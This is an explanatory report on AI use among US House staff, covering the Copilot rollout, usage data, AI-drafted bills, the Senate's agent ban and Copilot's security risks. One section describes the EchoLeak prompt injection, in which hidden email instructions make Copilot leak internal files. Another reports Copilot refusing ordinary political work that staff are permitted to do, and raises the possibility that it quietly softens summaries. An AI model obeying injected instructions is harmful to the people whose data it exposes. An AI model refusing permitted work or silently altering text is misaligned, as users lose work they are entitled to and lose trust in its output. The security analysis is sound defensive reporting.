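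Most of the staff the Post asked did not know the rules. One former senior aide described his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude as a "free-for-all". The reporters interviewed just over two dozen lawmakers and staff, some anonymously, so the interviews are not a measure of the whole House. But they fit with Wilson's testimony that staff at every training session she had led on Capitol Hill were unsure what they were allowed to do. She told Tews that the technology offices avoid giving detailed instructions because they want each Member to decide how far their staff should go in using AI. Some Members have banned it entirely, while others have adopted it enthusiastically.

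Staff who break the rules can lose access to AI tools, be suspended or dismissed, or in theory even be fined or imprisoned. Yet nobody the Post interviewed knew of the House or Senate formally disciplining anyone, and people familiar with House operations knew of no enforcement action by the CAO. The CAO's spokesperson declined to comment on enforcement. The CAO may have handled cases privately, but penalties are unlikely to deter staff who have never heard of them being imposed.

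Part of the difficulty is that the CAO's controls on devices and the network cannot detect whether a manager approved a letter or who made the last edit to a bill. The House relies largely on staff to report their colleagues or themselves. Offices are better placed to notice violations, and some do. One congressional press secretary caught an assistant using AI against office policy and dealt with it in what she called "a very robust conversation". Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, requires training and carries out unannounced spot checks.

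The House encourages offices to write their own AI policies, and in theory an office must have one before it can get Copilot. Nobody has published how many do. A good office policy could at least tell staff which manager has to approve a draft. The *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy* goes further than the reported House rules by putting unpublished draft legislation and private emails off limits. It also tells staff to check that the House or Senate has approved a tool before using it, which is hard because so many of them don't know which tools are on the approved list.

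## The Copilot rollout and the assistants that followed

On 17 September 2025, almost eighteen months after the block, Speaker Mike Johnson announced at the Congressional Hackathon that 6,000 House staff would get access to Microsoft Copilot that autumn. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* reported that it would be a one-year pilot, and that the CAO had promised access for a "sizable portion of staff" in each office.

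Technical staff had been testing Copilot since June, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House*, and the CAO planned to add early adopters and leadership staff between September and November. On 17 December Stephanie Bice, who still chaired the modernization subcommittee, told a hearing that 150 Member offices had licences. She said every Member, committee, leadership and support office would be able to get them in January, according to the transcript, the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026). Wilson testified that Microsoft began delivering training at the House in February, so some offices had licences before the training started.

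### What had changed since the block

In March 2024 Copilot was not an approved cloud service. By September 2025 the CAO had reviewed it, along with ChatGPT, Gemini, Apple Intelligence and Adobe's cloud software, according to a letter to staff that FedScoop described.

Microsoft's product names again make it hard to tell what the House bought. Johnson spoke of "Microsoft Copilot chat", Microsoft's name for the basic chatbot, but the announcement described two levels of access. Members and staff would get the chatbot, with "heightened legal and data protections", and a limited number of people in each office would also get Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can draw on their email and their files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. The CAO told staff that its agreement with Microsoft was for the Microsoft 365 product, so the 6,000 licences were almost certainly for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

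It is less clear whether this is a government version. Szpindor had promised to review one, and the "heightened" protections suggest that the House got better than standard commercial terms. But neither Axios nor FedScoop reported which Microsoft cloud the House uses or which outside security authorisation the CAO relied on. The Senate, by contrast, told staff in a memo published by 404 Media that its own tool, Copilot Chat, runs in Microsoft's government cloud and meets federal and Senate cybersecurity requirements.

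The price had probably fallen too. In 2025 several AI companies offered their products to federal agencies for $1. Johnson's office told Axios that the offer extended to Congress and that the office was discussing that price with Microsoft. Nobody has published the final figure. POPVOX found no payment naming Copilot in House spending records from January 2025 to March 2026. The CAO made six payments to Microsoft in that period, totalling about $2.18 million, but the descriptions are too generic to show what any of them was for.

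Szpindor called $1 licence deals "short-term offers" and told offices that the CAO was still working out whether they were viable for the House. The House will find it harder to refuse a higher price at renewal once staff have built their routines around an assistant.

House leaders' goals had also changed. The 2024 notice was meant to prevent a leak, while Johnson talked about "extraordinary savings" and winning "the AI race". In a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, people familiar with House operations gave a more practical reason: Congress could not oversee an executive branch full of AI if it fell behind in using it. Officials also thought Copilot suited a chamber that already ran on Microsoft software, and that it would keep congressional work inside one system. Keeping work there would address the main objection to the block, which was that it gave staff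 a reason to take their work to personal accounts.

### How many people use it

Three months after the announcement, 150 Member offices had licences. That was about 34 percent of all Member offices, based on the total of 441 lawmakers, including six non-voting members, that Wilson gave at the December hearing. By August 2026 roughly half of the 6,000 licences were in use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and the House had extended the deal. If each licence covers one person, that is about 3,000 users, or 30 percent of a workforce of roughly 10,000.

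These numbers measure access better than use. An office with a single licence would count among the 150, and a licence "in use" might belong to someone who opens Copilot every hour or to someone who accepted it in January and forgot about it. The unused half is just as hard to interpret, because some Members ban AI, an office is supposed to have its own AI policy before it can get Copilot, and some staff prefer other assistants. According to POPVOX, House offices spent about $71,000 on identifiable AI tools in the first quarter of 2026, mostly on ChatGPT, which was 3.5 times as much as they spent a year earlier. Many offices were evidently still willing to pay for other AI tools after Copilot became available to all of them.

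Even frequent use would not prove that Copilot helps. A caseworker who checks every summary of an incoming letter against the original might save no time, while one who skips the check might save an hour a day but miss an appeal deadline. To measure the benefit, the House would have to compare reply times and errors before and after an office got its licences. The staged rollout also allowed a comparison with the roughly 290 Member offices still waiting in December, though an imperfect one because the offices that went first were probably the keenest. The House has published neither comparison.

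The available evidence is mostly anecdotal, and not all of it concerns Copilot. Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields, estimated that AI saves her three or four hours a week, but she described using Claude. A Republican aide said he uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills but did not estimate how much time it saves.

### Whether AI is swamping the bill drafters

AI assistants that save time in a Member's office can also create extra work elsewhere. Lawyers at the House Office of the Legislative Counsel turn Members' ideas into legal text, and staff increasingly send them chatbot-written drafts. Someone who has advised the office on technology told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing such drafts than they would writing the bills from scratch. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* compared Politico's story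 with testimony by Warren Burke, who heads the office.

Politico cited a 72 percent rise in requests. The office received 5,623 in the first 60 days of the current Congress, up from 3,271 in the same period of the previous one. Over the first 13 months, however, requests rose only 5.7 percent, from 21,979 to 23,239. For the rest of those 13 months after the first 60 days, the office received 17,616 requests, about 6 percent fewer than the 18,708 in the same period of the previous Congress. Members seem to have sent in their requests sooner, which is hard to reconcile with a growing number of machine-written bills.

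Neither count separates requests that involved AI from those that didn't, and neither measures how long a request takes. The office could be overwhelmed by about as many requests as before if each one now came with three pages of plausible but faulty text. Burke testified that text from outside the office, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. He spoke of AI's effect only as a forecast, saying the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload".

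The errors that drafters described to Politico would take time to find. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI struggles to determine whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Another person gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states and so excludes Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Chatbots also cite the wrong sections of existing law. Only a lawyer who understands what the Member wanted would notice some of these mistakes, and the office's attorneys have on average 22 percent less experience than three Congresses ago, though there are 59 percent more of them.

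So the claim about fixing drafts is plausible, but the figures offer little support for the claim that AI is overwhelming the office. The office could settle the matter by recording which requests arrive with a draft attached, whether AI helped to write it, and how many hours the lawyers spend on it. Staff might not be honest about using AI, since one told Politico that it still feels taboo. Politico's story also doesn't show how well the Copilot rollout has gone, because it was about bills that staff and outside groups wrote with Claude and ChatGPT. A group of the office's own staff is evaluating Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

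### An assistant that avoids politics

Copilot declines some of the most common tasks of congressional staff. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it is designed to turn down political requests and will not criticize a party, politician or political group. One staff member shared a reply in which Copilot listed tweets attacking Democrats or Republicans among the requests it declines.

It is unclear how consistently the filter works. POPVOX Foundation wrote in a comment on Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* that House staff had told it that Copilot "occasionally" blocked outputs flagged as political. It is also unclear whether Microsoft or the House chose the setting.

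One argument for the filter is that the CAO is a nonpartisan office and might not want to supply software that writes attacks on half the Members it serves. House rules also forbid staff to use official resources for campaigning, and an aide who asks for an attack on an opponent may be close to breaking that rule.

But criticism is a normal part of official work in a legislature. A press secretary has to explain why the Member voted against the other party's budget, and a committee aide has to prepare hostile questions for a cabinet secretary. If Copilot won't produce the text, the aide can write it unaided or use ChatGPT or Claude. The latter would put unpublished political plans, which an office may guard as closely as its casework, into an assistant other than the one the House chose partly for its security. The filter probably hinders the minority party more, since opposing the majority's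 agenda is so much of its job.

It would be worse for Copilot to quietly soften a summary of a Member's attack on the president than to refuse outright, because the aide might not notice the change. There is no public evidence that Copilot does this, but the House could easily test for it by giving Copilot matching requests about each party and comparing the answers.

### The leak risk that remains

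Microsoft 365 Copilot makes caseworkers less likely to paste a letter into an unapproved service. It also creates a new risk, because it reads messages from strangers in the same session as an employee's private files.

In June 2025, the month House technical staff began testing, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass internal information to the attacker. The employee did not need to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had affected no customers.

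Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Fixing one route does not remove the underlying weakness, because a language model has no fully reliable way to distinguish text it should follow from text it should only read. This is a problem for any employer, but especially for a congressional office, which has to accept mail from people it does not know. In the first half of 2026, the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer recorded 182 million inbound emails to the House, blocked 51 million and withdrew another 86,754 malicious messages after delivery. Most of the blocked and withdrawn messages were presumably ordinary phishing and spam, but the withdrawn ones had already reached House inboxes.

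How much an attacker could take depends on what Copilot can open. Microsoft's sensitivity labels mark a document as confidential and can restrict what people and software do with it. Every office had been eligible for Copilot since January 2026, but in its report for the first half of that year, the CAO wrote that it was still moving toward testing the labels in production. The same team was working to let House and other legislative branch staff share files more easily through Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint. Both projects are sensible, but expanding sharing before the labels are in place is risky because it gives Copilot more files to find.

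The CAO has not reported a leak through Copilot. It dealt with five major security incidents and 163 lesser events in those six months, but did not disclose whether any involved AI.

### The chatbot of June 2026

In June 2026 the House AI Center released a chatbot to all House staff. The Office of the Chief Administrative Officer called it "the House's first premium enterprise AI solution" and said it followed a successful pilot, but did not name the product or explain how it judged the pilot.

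Nothing published identifies the chatbot. It could be a form of Copilot, which the House had also introduced through a pilot. But the House had offered paid Copilot licences to every office since January, so "first" would be an odd description, and 6,000 licences would not cover all staff. The CAO also names Microsoft Copilot elsewhere in the same report, in a passage on training. The main alternatives are the products that Johnson's office said the House was evaluating in September 2025: ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and USAi, the General Services Administration's AI platform for federal agencies.

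Because of this omission, outsiders cannot look up the vendor's terms or find out whether this chatbot also refuses political requests. If it accepts them, staff may have less reason to use personal accounts for political work. The chatbot's release also makes Copilot's uptake harder to interpret, because someone who doesn't use their Copilot licence may be using the newer chatbot every day.

The CAO also introduced narrower AI tools in 2026. Since January the House has used AI to caption floor proceedings in English and Spanish. In February the CAO gave its service desk HelixGPT, which suggests fixes for technical problems. CaseCompass is a dashboard of casework trends, and eighteen Member offices are testing a version that uses AI to tag cases by subject.

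### From chatbots to agents

Some staff have started building their own tools. Zack Florman, communications director for Representative Laura Friedman, had no coding background when he used a personal Gemini subscription to make The Capitol Wire, a website that tracks changes to the floor schedule and summarizes bills. He built it in his own time, according to Keeping Pace. The risk was low because the information was public, but a caseworker who built a similar tool for disability claims would put constituents' records into software that nobody at the House had reviewed.

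On 28 July 2026 the modernization subcommittee gave such people an official route, the AI Innovators Pipeline. Participants get a secure sandbox where they can experiment without touching live systems, and technical experts from the House AI Center mentor them while they build. The Committee on House Administration's announcement, *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026), adds that the subcommittee has worked with the CAO on staffing the AI Center, which Wilson had described in March as having no dedicated staff. It does not explain what kinds of House data participants may use or how a finished tool gets from the sandbox into an office.

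The same day, Bice asked for money to develop My Intelligent Assistant, or Mia, but did not publish the amount. The Committee on House Administration's *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent* (2026) describes Mia as a customizable agent "connected to data sources throughout the House" that would find information, interact with House systems and help with essential tasks. The House Appropriations Committee and its legislative branch subcommittee still had to approve the request.

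"Interact" could mean that Mia only reads information, or that it can also change records and send messages. A careful employee may catch a wrong answer, but a mistaken change or message would take effect before anyone looked at it. The CAO is separately planning a secure store of constituent data for each Member, who would decide which applications may use it. The House has not announced that Mia would be one of them, but the proposal would need the same kind of permission, set for each Member and each type of data.

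The Senate has been stricter. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices may not use the more advanced AI tools now central to the debate over regulation. *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) describes the rule as a ban on any platform that can access internal drives, email, Teams chats or other Senate resources on its own, which excludes Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. This is consistent with the memo that 404 Media published, in which the Senate assured staff that Copilot Chat can access only what they put in a prompt.

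By that standard, the Senate would probably have to reject the version of Copilot that the House bought, because its main advantage over a plain chatbot is that it can search a user's email and files. Still, the House does not appear to have approved any autonomous agents, which can run an entire workflow alone. Keeping Pace distinguishes them from embedded agents, such as Copilot in Word, which need a person at the keyboard for each step. The CAO calls HelixGPT an agent, but the tool advises a technician, who then resolves the problem. The House's full AI policy is internal, so outsiders cannot tell whether it forbids autonomous agents or the CAO has not approved one.

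The Senate's rule protects better against an attack like EchoLeak, because an assistant that cannot open a mailbox on its own cannot search it for secrets. But staff have to find and paste in every document themselves, and they may paste the wrong one. The House has accepted more risk in exchange for a more useful assistant, and Mia would extend that tradeoff from one employee's files to systems across the chamber.
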